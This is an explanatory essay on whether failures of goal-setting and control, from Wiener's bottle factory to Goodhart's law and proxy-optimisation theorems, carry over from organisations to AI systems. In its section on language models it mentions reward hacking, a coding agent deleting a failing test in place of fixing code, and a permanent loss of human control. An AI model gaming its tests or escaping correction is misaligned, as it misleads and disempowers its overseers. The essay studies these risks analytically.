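# Whether the problems of communication, control and goal-setting are independent of technology, and what that implies for AI risk

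## Wiener's statement of the problem and the terms used here

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), adapted from a December 1959 lecture, describes a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum output. The factory works as intended, but it makes far more bottles than anyone will buy. The unsold stock bankrupts the owner before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

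Wiener thought that anyone who gives a purpose to a powerful agency faces the same problems, whether the agency is made of metal or of people. In this report, the "general claim" is that problems of communication, control, goal-setting and coordination arise for anything that pursues an aim powerfully enough, whatever it is made of and however it came about. People who accept this claim still disagree about whether it gives anyone a reason to worry about a particular AI system, which is a separate question from whether the claim is true.

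### What goes wrong in the factory

Every part of the factory works, and Wiener looked for the fault in the relation between owner and machine. He expected bad results wherever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" work together on a purpose that one has only partly conveyed to the other. The owner asked for "as many bottles as possible" but left out "for as long as people buy them", probably because a human foreman would not have needed to be told.

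The machine then has a purpose that resembles the owner's but is not the same. Wiener called this a "colorful imitation" of what we really desire, and illustrated it with W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". A father wishes on a talisman for £200 and gets exactly that sum, offered by his son's employer as consolation after factory machinery kills the son. An imitation can arise even when the owner's message reaches the machine intact, because people are often wrong about what they want. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be.

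Wiener had in mind machinery that acts so fast and irrevocably that its users lack the information to stop it before it has finished. The bottle factory is a mild case, because the owner could switch it off on any day of those six months but doesn't know that he should. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles may be healthy but he gets no feedback about their position, so he cannot stand up. An off switch is of little use to an owner who lacks such feedback, and the difficulty grows when the machine and its owner work on different time scales.

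Wiener warned that if we cannot interfere once the machine has started, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the right one. The warning is conditional, since an owner who looks into the warehouse every Friday can still correct a careless instruction. In a later book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener observed that people ordinarily reach their goals by comparing progress with expectation as they go, which lets them turn back in time, and that they lose this chance with a machine nobody can inspect until the end.

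### The terms

The owner of the factory is a *principal*, the person or group on whose behalf something acts. The factory is an *agent*, which can be any person, organisation or machine that acts for a principal. The *objective* is what the principal has actually set, trained or paid the agent to achieve, in this case output. Output is also a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants, presumably profit. *Misalignment* is a difference between what the agent pursues and what the principal wants.

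Some arithmetic, which is not Wiener's, shows how a proxy can serve well for years and then fail. Suppose that a bottle costs 6 cents to make and sells for 10, and that the factory makes *q* bottles a month, of which customers will take at most *d*. The monthly profit in dollars is then

profit = 0.10 × min(*q*, *d*) − 0.06 × *q*

Let *d* be one million. Below that figure, every extra bottle adds 4 cents to profit, so an owner who watches only output loses nothing by it. Above it, every extra bottle costs 6 cents and earns nothing. A factory that makes two million bottles a month loses $20,000 a month, and one that makes three million loses $80,000. If the owner takes six months to find out, the total loss is $120,000 or $480,000. The objective is the same at every level of output. The damage depends on how far the factory can push production past the point where more output starts to reduce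 profit, and on how long the owner takes to notice.

An *optimiser* is a system that reliably pushes the world towards a narrow set of outcomes. The narrower the set and the more obstacles the system overcomes, the more powerful it is. A factory that halts when the sand runs out is a weaker optimiser than one that finds another supplier, works around a broken furnace and borrows money to pay for both. Under the same instruction, the stronger optimiser will ruin its owner sooner.

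### Machines of flesh and blood

Wiener had applied the point to organisations a decade before the bottle factory. In the 1954 revision of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he called bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood". He held that people who entrust their decisions to these will get no right answers unless they ask the right questions, just as with machines of metal. He reasoned that once an organisation uses human beings as "cogs and levers and rods", it matters little what the parts are made of.

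Wiener asserted this comparison more than he argued for it, and it applies only to people whom an organisation uses as parts, "not in their full right as responsible human beings". A clerk who can tell managers that the warehouse is full is not being used that way. Steve Heims, who introduced a 1989 reprint of the book, recalls that the first edition attacked forms of organisation in which all orders come from above and none return. So on Wiener's account, a company resembles the bottle factory to the extent that it has removed people's means of correcting it. One test of the general claim is how far real corporations fit that description.

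Wiener's confidence that machines and living things pose the same problem came from wartime engineering. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) describes working with Julian Bigelow on aiming anti-aircraft guns. Aeroplanes had become so fast relative to shells that the gunner had to fire at where the plane would be, which the apparatus had to predict. Because a man was flying the plane and another was usually pointing the gun, they needed a description of human beings that could go into the same equations as the machinery. They found it in feedback. A system with feedback measures the difference between its intended and actual motion, and uses that difference to make the next correction. A ship's steering engine works this way, and they supposed that a hand reaching for a pencil does too.

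The supposition could be tested. When feedback is too strong, a rudder overshoots, swings back too far the other way, and ends up oscillating wildly. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients behave like this when they try to pick something up. Rosenblueth replied at once that some do, and that the condition is called purpose tremor and often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. This parallel between machines and patients explains the subtitle of *Cybernetics*, "control and communication in the animal and the machine". Wiener took the field's name from the Greek for steersman and made the message its central concept. A message may travel by "electrical, mechanical, or nervous means".

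The psychologist Steven Pinker still uses this idea in an essay that takes Wiener's book as its starting point. He explains purpose as control guided by the gap between the current state of the world and a goal state, and treats evolved brains as only the most familiar example. Purpose tremor is good evidence that one theory of steering covers both nerves and rudders. But it is evidence about how a system reaches a goal, and the factory owner goes bankrupt because of a problem with the goal itself. The tremor doesn't show where a goal came from or whether it was the right one.

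### Where Wiener was wrong

The general claim would be weak if it depended on Wiener's understanding of actual devices. In *Norbert Wiener’s Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2019) points out that Wiener missed the computer revolution. Wiener expected the price of a computer to fall from hundreds of thousands of dollars to tens of thousands, and perhaps to a few thousand for a small one that could run a factory. He also thought that artificial limbs controlled directly by the wearer's nerves were close, but seventy years later they were still at a very early stage. Lloyd excuses him by saying that the transistor did not exist yet, which is not quite right, since Bell Laboratories had one working in December 1947. Lloyd's remark that computers learn as slowly and painfully as teenagers is also out of date.

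Arthur Samuel, who wrote a famous checkers-playing program at IBM, pointed out two errors in his comments on one of Wiener's papers (Samuel, 1981). He noted that Wiener had expected the automatic factory too soon, having overlooked how much even menial factory work depends on sight. Samuel also noted that Wiener had doubted machines were about to take over transcription, translation and filing, but handling information turned out to be the computer's main use.

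None of this affects the bottle factory example, where the arithmetic is the same whether relays or microchips run the line. Lloyd's more relevant criticism is that cybernetics gave engineers rockets and telephone switching, but its extension to society at large was an almost complete failure and produced few if any useful developments in social organisation. This suggests that people can recognise a problem that bureaus and machines share without finding a remedy that works for both, though it does not refute the claim that the problem is shared.

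Samuel also made a more direct objection in *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or follow from these by rules the programmer laid down. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the passage. Wiener could have accepted much of this, since the bottle factory has no will either and ruins its owner by carrying out an instruction. He had already predicted, in an unpublished 1949 essay quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, that machines would do what we ask of them and not what we ought to ask.

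The two men's real disagreement was about learning. Wiener had pointed out that after ten to twenty hours of practice and instruction, checkers programs could beat the person who programmed them, using tactics nobody had foreseen. He concluded that their makers no longer had complete control of them. In 1954 he had used the Monkey's Paw as his image for machines that cannot learn, and the genie in the bottle, which is under no obligation to decide as we would have, for machines that can. By the time of *God and Golem, Inc.*, he expected learning machines to be literal-minded as well.

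### Language models and AI risk

In that book Wiener defined learning in a way that still fits. A system that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones learns if it adjusts how it does so to improve its performance by some "criterion of merit". A language model, the kind of AI behind present chatbots and coding agents, begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers run an enormous amount of text through it, and an automatic procedure gradually alters the numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. The resulting model can continue text but does not yet carry out tasks. In the next stage, post-training, developers typically have the model imitate examples of good answers and then produce its own answers, which are scored. The scores may come from human raters, from a second model that predicts what raters would prefer,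 or from a mechanical check such as whether a program passes its tests. The procedure then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, notes that improvements in capability increasingly come from this later stage. Developers choose what earns a high score, rather than typing an objective into the model as the owner does with the factory. The scores are proxies for what developers want, and the model leaves training with whatever tendencies earned high scores. Developers call it *reward hacking* when a model scores well without doing what they meant the score to capture.

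"AI risk" covers harms ranging from a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code, so that somebody loses an afternoon's work, to a permanent loss of human control, in which people can no longer correct AI systems or shut them down. An owner who has lost one factory can write a better instruction for the next, but a permanent loss of control allows no second attempt. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control), and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. Wiener's problem bears most directly on malfunctions, because in malicious use the agent may do exactly what a malicious principal wants. Wiener also feared malicious use. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he thought the machines of his day were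 far too crude to take control of humanity by themselves, and worried instead that people might use them to control everyone else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has separate headings for defining a system's purpose and for assessing the risk of losing control of it.

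## What it means for a problem to be independent of technology

Wiener held that a bureau and a bottle factory can go wrong in the same way, although they differ in *implementation*, meaning what a system consists of and how it came about. People who call a problem "independent of technology" may mean any of four things:

- *Shared question*: the same question makes sense for every implementation, whatever the answer turns out to be.
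- *Shared failure*: under stated conditions, the same thing goes wrong in every implementation that meets them.
- *Equal severity*: the failure is as bad in one implementation as in another.
- *Shared remedy*: a fix that works for one implementation works for the others.

Suppose one factory owner gives the order "as many bottles as possible" to an automatic line, and another gives it to a human foreman. When the warehouse is full, the line will keep running, but the foreman will usually call the owner. If the owner pays him by the bottle and never takes his calls, the foreman will probably carry on too, and then both factories have the same failure. They may still lose different amounts. On the figures used earlier, a factory that makes three million bottles a month loses four times as much as one that makes two million. Even if the losses match, the second owner can fix the problem by paying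 the foreman a share of the profits, which would have no effect on an automatic line.

The general claim is that the same kind of failure occurs in different kinds of system, and people often draw conclusions from it that need further assumptions. Someone who argues that humanity can live with powerful AI because it has lived with powerful corporations also assumes that the failures would be similarly severe. A company that plans to manage its AI agents as it manages its staff assumes that the same remedies will work.

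### Shannon's channel

A result can be fully general without giving the numbers for a particular system. One example is a theorem about communication that Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, published in 1948. A *channel* is anything that takes in symbols at one end and delivers symbols at the other, and *noise* alters some of them at random on the way. Shannon measured information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. He proved that a noisy channel has a *capacity*, a maximum number of bits per symbol or per second. A sender who stays below the capacity can make errors as rare as he likes by encoding the message in long enough blocks, but no code makes this possible above the capacity.

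The simplest noisy channel carries 0s and 1s and flips each digit with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its capacity in bits per digit is

C = 1 − H(*p*), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

H(*p*) measures how uncertain the receiver is about whether the channel flipped a given digit. It is 0 for a channel that never errs and 1 for a channel that errs half the time, whose output is worthless. At *p* = 0.11 it is almost exactly 0.5, so the capacity is half a bit per digit, and a message of 1,000 bits needs at least about 2,000 digits. The proof doesn't depend on copper or electricity, so a clerk who miscopies 11 digits in every 100 at random has the same capacity as a faulty relay that flips digits at the same rate.

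For a telephone line with steady background hiss, the capacity in bits per second is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the range of frequencies the line carries, in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A line with 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits a second. With ten times as much noise, the same line can carry about 20,000. Every line has a limit beyond which errors become unavoidable, but somebody has to measure the line to find out where that limit is. The failure is shared and its severity varies.

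Two channels with the same capacity can also need different fixes. Imagine a channel that loses half its digits at random, leaves visible gaps, and delivers the rest correctly. Its capacity is half a bit per digit, the same as the careless clerk's. If the receiver can reply to the sender, he can ask for the missing digits again. This doesn't work with the clerk, because the receiver can't tell which digits are wrong. The sender has to add extra digits instead, arranged so that the receiver can work out where the errors are.

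Even the failure is shared only among channels that meet the theorem's conditions. If noise flips a quarter of the digits at random, the capacity is about 0.19 bits per digit. Coding theorists have proved that if a saboteur who knows the code and reads the whole encoded message chooses which quarter to flip, the rate at which anyone can guarantee correct delivery falls to zero as messages get longer. Only the first channel is usable, although the question and the number of wrong digits are the same for both.

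### Behaviour and material

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued for this kind of generality in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He wrote that cybernetics deals with "ways of behaving", whereas books on the theory of machines usually deal with levers and cogs. If a quantity oscillates regularly, it matters little whether it is the position of a point on a wheel or the voltage in a circuit. "The materiality is irrelevant", he wrote. His subject was "all possible machines", including those that neither people nor nature had yet made. He compared this to geometry, which began with the shapes of real objects and grew into a framework in which those shapes are special cases. Physicists, he added, study massless springs, which do not exist, because the theory helps them understand a watch.

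Ashby also gave an exact test for when two machines share a structure. They are *isomorphic* if a one-to-one renaming of states and inputs turns the complete description of one into that of the other. In his example, two machines each have four states and two possible inputs. Their tables of moves look unrelated, but become identical when we rename the second machine's states *h*, *j*, *g* and *k* as the first machine's *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and pair off the inputs.

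Physical systems can pass the same test. Ashby described an axle that turns a heavy wheel through a spring while the wheel drags in a trough of liquid. Beside it he set an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistance and a capacitor. With input *w* and output *z*, both obey

*a* *z*″ + *b* *z*′ + *c* *z* = *w*

where *z*′ is the rate at which the output changes and *z*″ is the rate at which *z*′ changes. The number *a* stands for the wheel's inertia or the coil's inductance, *b* for friction or electrical resistance, and *c* for the stiffness of the spring or the inverse of the capacitance. Once someone has matched the numbers, an observer who sees only inputs and outputs will never tell the two apart. Ashby warned that an isomorphism may hold only over a certain range. A real spring will snap if the axle turns far enough.

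Isomorphic machines have much more in common than the general claim requires. If the wheel keeps overshooting, thicker liquid will steady it, and a larger resistance will do the same for the circuit, so a remedy for one can be translated into a remedy for the other. Nobody has shown that a corporation and a language model are isomorphic, and it would be very surprising if they were. The general claim requires only that both meet the conditions of the same result, as the clerk and the relay do.

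A mere analogy offers less than this. Someone who calls head office the brain of a company has not specified which states of the company correspond to which states of a brain, or named a condition that both meet. We therefore can't reliably infer anything about companies from what we learn about brains. An analogy can still be a good place to start. Ashby thought that related fields can supply each other with suggestions, but not proofs. Wiener and Bigelow had only a suggestion about human movement until Rosenblueth told them about patients with purpose tremor.

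Technology-independence is also distinct from the thesis in the philosophy of mind that a mind can run on any material with the right organisation, silicon as well as neurons. A philosopher who thinks that no computer will ever understand anything can still accept that the bottle factory bankrupts its owner, since the factory needs no mind to do it. Someone else may be sure that silicon can think but still reject the general claim, perhaps because he expects any real mind to grasp what people meant. The thesis about minds is also narrower in one respect, because it concerns only material. Two language models can run on identical chips and behave very differently because their developers trained them differently. A problem is therefore independent of technology only if it persists through changes in training as well as in hardware.

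### Whether so general a claim has any content

A claim that covers bureaus, factories and chatbots may cover them only by being vague. The economist Kenneth Boulding described this problem in *General Systems Theory* (1956, reprinted in *Systems Research for Behavioral Science*), writing that "we always pay for generality by sacrificing content" and that "all we can say about practically everything is almost nothing". He was nonetheless defending general systems theory, an attempt to find theoretical models common to many sciences. He called for an "optimum degree of generality" for each purpose, somewhere between meaningless particulars and empty universal truths. The modest version of his programme was to find models that apply in at least two fields.

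The philosopher R. C. Buck attacked the whole enterprise in the same year. A seminar announcement in Portland State University's *Systems Science Friday Noon Seminar Series* paraphrases two of his criticisms. The first is that nobody can think of anything that isn't a system, so the concept is logically empty. The second is that nerve impulses, rumours and epidemics may all fit similar equations by coincidence. Cybernetics was less open to these criticisms than general systems theory. According to *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*, early cybernetics was largely about engineering, and its models turned out to apply elsewhere fairly straightforwardly, while general systems theory had philosophical aims from the start. But the general claim is broad enough for Buck's objections to apply to it too.

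A general theorem is informative when its conditions can fail. Shannon's result covers clerks and relays but not the saboteur, so we learn something when we find that a channel meets its conditions. Buck's comparison of rumours to epidemics also depends on a condition. An epidemic grows only while each case causes, on average, more than one new case. A rumour follows this rule if people repeat it after a single hearing, but not if they must first hear it from several friends. Different systems can also share an equation for a physical reason. Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the biologist who founded general systems theory, pointed out in 1950 that the same differential equations describe flows of liquid, heat and electric current, as *Beginnings of General System Theory* recounts. In each case, a quantity that is neither created nor destroyed flows in proportion to a difference in pressure, temperature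 or voltage. The shared equation doesn't describe turbulent water, because its flow is not proportional to the difference in pressure.

The bottle factory passes this test. It bankrupts its owner if the order rewards output without limit, if the factory can make more than customers will buy, and if the owner doesn't find out in time. Anyone can check these conditions before any bottles go unsold. A factory that can make only 900,000 bottles a month, in a market that will buy a million, doesn't meet the second condition, so it can follow the same order indefinitely and earn $36,000 a month.

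Buck's complaint becomes serious when the conditions are vague. The general claim is about anything that pursues an aim "powerfully enough". If that means "powerfully enough to cause trouble", the claim is true by definition and no observation could count against it. A stone would also count as an optimiser if all it had to do was reliably stay where it is. The definition of an optimiser given earlier avoids this by making power a matter of degree. We still need to show how much power produces which failure, and the answer may differ for each of Wiener's problems.

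The statistician Cosma Shalizi made the sceptical case more concretely in a 1990s draft of his online notebook *Cybernetics*. He wrote that control in animals, machines and societies differs a good deal in its details, and that the similarities are at the level of "you must have an information channel". He also thought that the fields concerned had long since absorbed such ideas, a judgment he called overly optimistic in 2021. That correction matters more here than his original view, because even a platitude about feedback is useful to an organisation that has no feedback. Boulding identified a more specific limit when he observed that Shannon's concept of information does not deal with meaning. The order for as many bottles as possible reached the factory without error, but it was the wrong order, and the owner could not have learned that from any theorem about channel capacity.

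### Turbojets in 1930

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind present AI, has a well-known argument against working on safety too early. In a BBC interview in June 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he compared asking how to make human-level AI safe with asking someone in 1930, when nobody had built a turbojet, how to make one safe. Engineers later made jets extremely reliable, and LeCun said in 2024 that they did this through decades of careful refinement, without any special recipe for safety.

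LeCun's argument is about remedies. He accepts that we can ask whether a machine is safe, and his turbojet comparison doesn't imply that an unsafe machine would do no harm. He denies that anyone can find the remedy without a design to work on. His own proposals fit this reading. He has sketched an architecture in which an AI system plans its actions to satisfy objectives, including guardrails. This is an answer to the problem of goal-setting that is specific to one design. So someone can fully accept the general claim and still agree with LeCun's comparison.

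Much about safe jet travel was knowable in 1930. An aircraft must stay controllable when an engine stops, it must carry enough fuel to reach another airfield, and passengers at high altitude must have air to breathe. These requirements follow from the job of carrying people through the sky, whatever engine the aircraft uses. Engineers still had to learn how to meet them. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two Comets broke up in the air in 1954. The designers knew that the cabin had to hold pressure. Investigators pressurised a fuselage in a water tank over and over until it burst, which showed that repeated flights had fatigued the metal.

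Communication engineering has a similar history, but no one died. Shannon's 1948 theorem set a limit on what any code could do and proved that some codes could come close to it, but it did not provide a practical one. Engineers found one in 1993. In the intervening 45 years, they knew which goals were impossible and how far their best designs fell short. Ashby's law of requisite variety, which sets a minimum on the range of responses a controller needs, also applies before anyone has chosen a design.

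The reply to LeCun therefore succeeds for requirements but largely fails for remedies. Before seeing any design, one can say that people must be able to find out what a powerful agent is doing in time to stop it, but not how to train a language model so that this holds. LeCun's account of how remedies come about also assumes that engineers survive their failures and can build again, as they did after the Comet crashes. His comparison also fits less well now that developers have capable AI systems to take apart and test.

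### Delegation as the shared structure

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, describes the shared structure using the *principal-agent problem* from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. LaCroix treats AI alignment as "a special case of more general coordination problems", which can arise whenever the agent's objective differs from the principal's true one, or whenever one of them knows something the other does not. LaCroix adds that a system usually has several principals, including people it affects who had no part in building it, so it may serve one group well and another badly.

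Predictive policing illustrates all three sources of trouble. The police want less crime. The software predicts where crime will occur from past arrests, which reflect where officers went more than where crimes took place. Heavily policed neighbourhoods therefore look dangerous, get more patrols and produce more arrests, while their residents have the least chance of correcting the model. A police chief with a paper map and pins could create the same feedback loop, so the failure doesn't depend on the software.

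LaCroix allows that the problems are more severe for some systems than for others. The paper's "scaling hypothesis" is that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread into more settings and affect more varied groups of people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because its target was narrow and easy to formalise. LaCroix wants institutions in which affected communities can contest how developers set objectives and judge results. Societies already handle many human agents this way, but the fact that human agents and AI pose problems with the same structure is not enough to show that the same institutions will work for AI.

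Buck could have criticised LaCroix's definition for ruling out very little, since nearly every act of delegation involves some difference in knowledge and LaCroix holds only that a problem *can* arise from it. The economic theory behind the definition is more precise. In its idealised model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that gets her what she wants even if their goals conflict, so the problem disappears in that case. LaCroix thinks that a badly specified objective can be enough to cause trouble with an AI system, whose values, unlike an employee's, come from its programming. The scaling hypothesis is easier to test than the definition, because evidence that a series of narrow systems were as hard to align as general-purpose ones would count against it.

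## Goal-setting: why a stated objective differs from what is wanted

LaCroix's contrast between a program and an employee raises the question of how much trouble an objective can cause by itself. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, imagined an agent that has nothing except an objective. This agent, the Outcome Pump, is a mindless device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user can set different chances of a reset for different outcomes. If the device resets 99% of the futures in which a coin lands heads and 1% of those in which it lands tails, the odds on tails go from even to 99 to 1.

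In the story, a user in a wheelchair has an elderly mother who is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept instructions in English, so the user shows it a photograph of her and sets it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The device also has an Emergency Regret Button, which makes any future in which the user presses it extremely improbable. A burning beam crushes the user before he can reach the button.

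The user in this story asked for distance, but he wanted his mother alive, unhurt and preferably not terrified. Nobody misunderstood him or wished him harm. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

That conclusion goes further than the story does, as some arithmetic of our own shows. Suppose that in 10,000 of every 100,000 possible futures a firefighter carries the mother out alive, in one an explosion throws her out, and in the rest she stays inside. If the device resets every future in which she is still inside, the rescue remains 10,000 times as likely as the explosion. Now suppose the settings favour distance so strongly that a future with the explosion is a million times as likely to escape a reset as one with the firefighter. The odds are then 100 to 1 in favour of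 the explosion. The simpler wish isn't safe either, because if fire crews usually arrive too late, she will most likely be dead when she is carried out. Both wishes leave out her survival, but how much harm this does depends on how strongly the device favours some futures over others. Yudkowsky allowed for this by listing three kinds of genie: those that are safe, those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent.

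In May 2024 he added a preface to correct readers who thought the essay claimed that an AI couldn't understand human values. He pointed out that the device is not an AI and that he was writing about how complex those values are. Current language models can describe a proper rescue in detail, but that doesn't show that a system built on one would carry it out. Working out how much an agent has to be told about the goal is a problem of communication.

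### Goodhart's law

Distance was a reasonable proxy insofar as people far from a fire are usually safer than people near it. The problem with such proxies is best known as Goodhart's law. In a paper on monetary policy for a 1975 conference called by the Reserve Bank of Australia, the economist Charles Goodhart suggested that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. He has described this as a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. The more familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, came later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. A high score stops being good evidence of ability if developers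 have trained the model on the test questions.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Hanoi. In 1902, French colonial officials who feared bubonic plague offered a reward for every dead rat. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, they paid one cent per tail instead. Residents handed in thousands of tails, and people soon noticed live rats without tails in the city. Some residents bred rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, they released the now-worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

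John and colleagues think that pressure towards this kind of failure arises when someone or something rewards or selects agents by the proxy, and there are ways to raise the proxy that don't serve the goal. Neither condition requires an intention to cheat. Their two dozen cases run from school tests and the body counts of the Vietnam War to search engines, peacocks and drug addiction. In the case of addiction, they treat the brain's dopamine signal as a proxy for the value of an action. Many addictive drugs raise the signal directly, so the brain overvalues taking them, although no part of the brain is trying to cheat.

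This breadth is good evidence for the general claim, but some cases are better evidence than others. The officials in Hanoi could have said what they wanted, whereas a biologist who treats peacock tails as a failed proxy must first decide what goal to ascribe to the peahen. The authors also admit that one of their central ideas, that proxies fail more readily in more complex systems, still needs rigorous testing.

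Selecting harder on a proxy can give worse results, even when the proxy stays the same and is accurate in most cases. Suppose 1,000 people take an employer's test, and one who is hopeless at the job gets the top score by buying the answers. An employer who hires the 100 highest scorers gets 99 good people and one cheat, while an employer who hires only the highest scorer gets the cheat.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports a mathematical result about the gap between a proxy and the true goal. When extreme gaps are rare enough relative to extreme values of the goal, selecting harder on the proxy keeps helping. As they become more common, selecting harder first becomes useless and then harmful. Goodhart's law is therefore a tendency with exceptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes the risks of proxies seriously, also accepts that a proxy need not become harmful and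 that stronger optimisation need not reduce what the designer wants. It recommends testing a proxy under the pressure it will face in use, because a correlation observed beforehand is weak evidence of how the proxy will perform.

### Paying for the measurable part

Economists reached a more exact version of the problem by asking why so many people work for a fixed wage. If incentives make people work harder, employers should use them wherever they can measure output. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, answered that most jobs have several parts, and that pay affects how workers divide their attention among those parts as well as how hard they work. They began with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

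In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a building contractor, the homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not how careful or helpful he is, and a job done without care is worthless to her. An hour spent on punctuality tires him exactly as much as an hour spent on care. He will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, because people take some pleasure in working, and will divide that time as she asks. They proved that under these assumptions the homeowner should pay a fixed wage and offer no bonus for punctuality.

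Suppose, for example, that the contractor will work 40 hours for the fixed wage, and that the job is worth $10 × (hours on care) × (hours on speed). If he divides his time equally, as she asks, the job is worth $4,000. Now she adds a small bonus for speed. Because only the hours he spends on speed earn him extra, he moves all his time to speed, and perhaps works 45 hours. The job is now worth nothing, although he is working harder and scoring better on the only measure she has.

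The result is this extreme because the contractor is indifferent between the two kinds of work. In the more general version of the model, a bonus may only need to be reduced, and sometimes it should be increased. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach higher-order thinking, rewarding basic skills would help with higher-order thinking too.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cited several employment patterns that fit their model. Piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and firms that use them often monitor quality carefully. In fast-food chains, franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. In the model, this difference comes from ownership, because a franchisee who neglects the restaurant bears the loss in its value himself, while a manager does not. Such patterns can have other causes. Holmstrom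 and Milgrom note that home-building contracts may lack deadlines because owners keep changing the design.

The failure in this model could occur with any agent that divides limited effort according to a score, but a fixed wage would not remedy it in every case. It works here because the contractor will do some useful work without a bonus. An Outcome Pump set to treat all outcomes alike does nothing, so the mother stays in the fire. Two other remedies that Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss look easier to apply to other kinds of agent. A principal can give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different agents, or can restrict what an agent may do besides the assigned work.

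### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when an agent fully optimises an objective that omits something its principal wants. In the model, the world has several attributes, and the principal wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The principal can put only some of the attributes into the agent's objective, and the agent has no other connection to what she wants.

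They first proved that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the objective counts, and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimising.

A small example shows how this affects the principal. Someone has ten units of a resource to split between two goods, *a* and *b*. The true value of a split is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of either good adds less value than the one before. The proxy counts only √*a*. We start with two units in *a* and eight in *b*, and move units from *b* to *a*.

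| *a* | *b* | Proxy, √*a* | True value, √*a* + √*b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

For the first three units, the proxy and the true value rise together, so anyone who checked the proxy then would have found it reliable. After that, the true value falls while the proxy keeps rising. Moving the last unit does the most damage, adding 0.16 to the proxy and taking 0.84 from the true value. The calculation is the same whether a teacher is dividing ten hours between tested arithmetic and untested writing, a ministry is dividing ten million dollars, or a program is allocating space on a web page.

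Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a larger example of the last kind. A content recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but its designers put only the first two into the objective. The total value of all four rises at first, levels off and then drops. This happens whichever two attributes the designers choose. The quantities are invented, so the result is evidence about the mathematics and not about any actual platform.

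In the square-root example, value stops falling at 3.16 because *b* cannot go below zero. The paper's second and better-known theorem covers cases where the outcome can be much worse. It requires, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under that condition, for any level of value, however low, fully optimising any incomplete proxy will end below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whatever procedure the agent uses.

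The philosopher Sven Neth criticises both parts of this theorem in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Because of the condition about the floor, the theorem doesn't show that optimising a proxy will in fact leave anyone worse off. If the floor is high, the principal may even gain. The other condition is too demanding, because it excludes any principal for whom there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail for such people too.

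Neth proposes a simpler condition, called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted good starts above its floor and every possible state with that good at its floor is worse than the start. Under this condition, full optimisation of the proxy must eventually leave the principal worse off than doing nothing. The square-root example meets the condition, since the start is worth 4.24 and no split with *b* at zero is worth more than 3.16. It would not if the principal had begun with one unit in each good and eight lying idle. That start is worth only 2, so even an agent that optimises only *a* would improve on it. Flawed objectives therefore do less harm, and may do good, when the starting state is wasteful.

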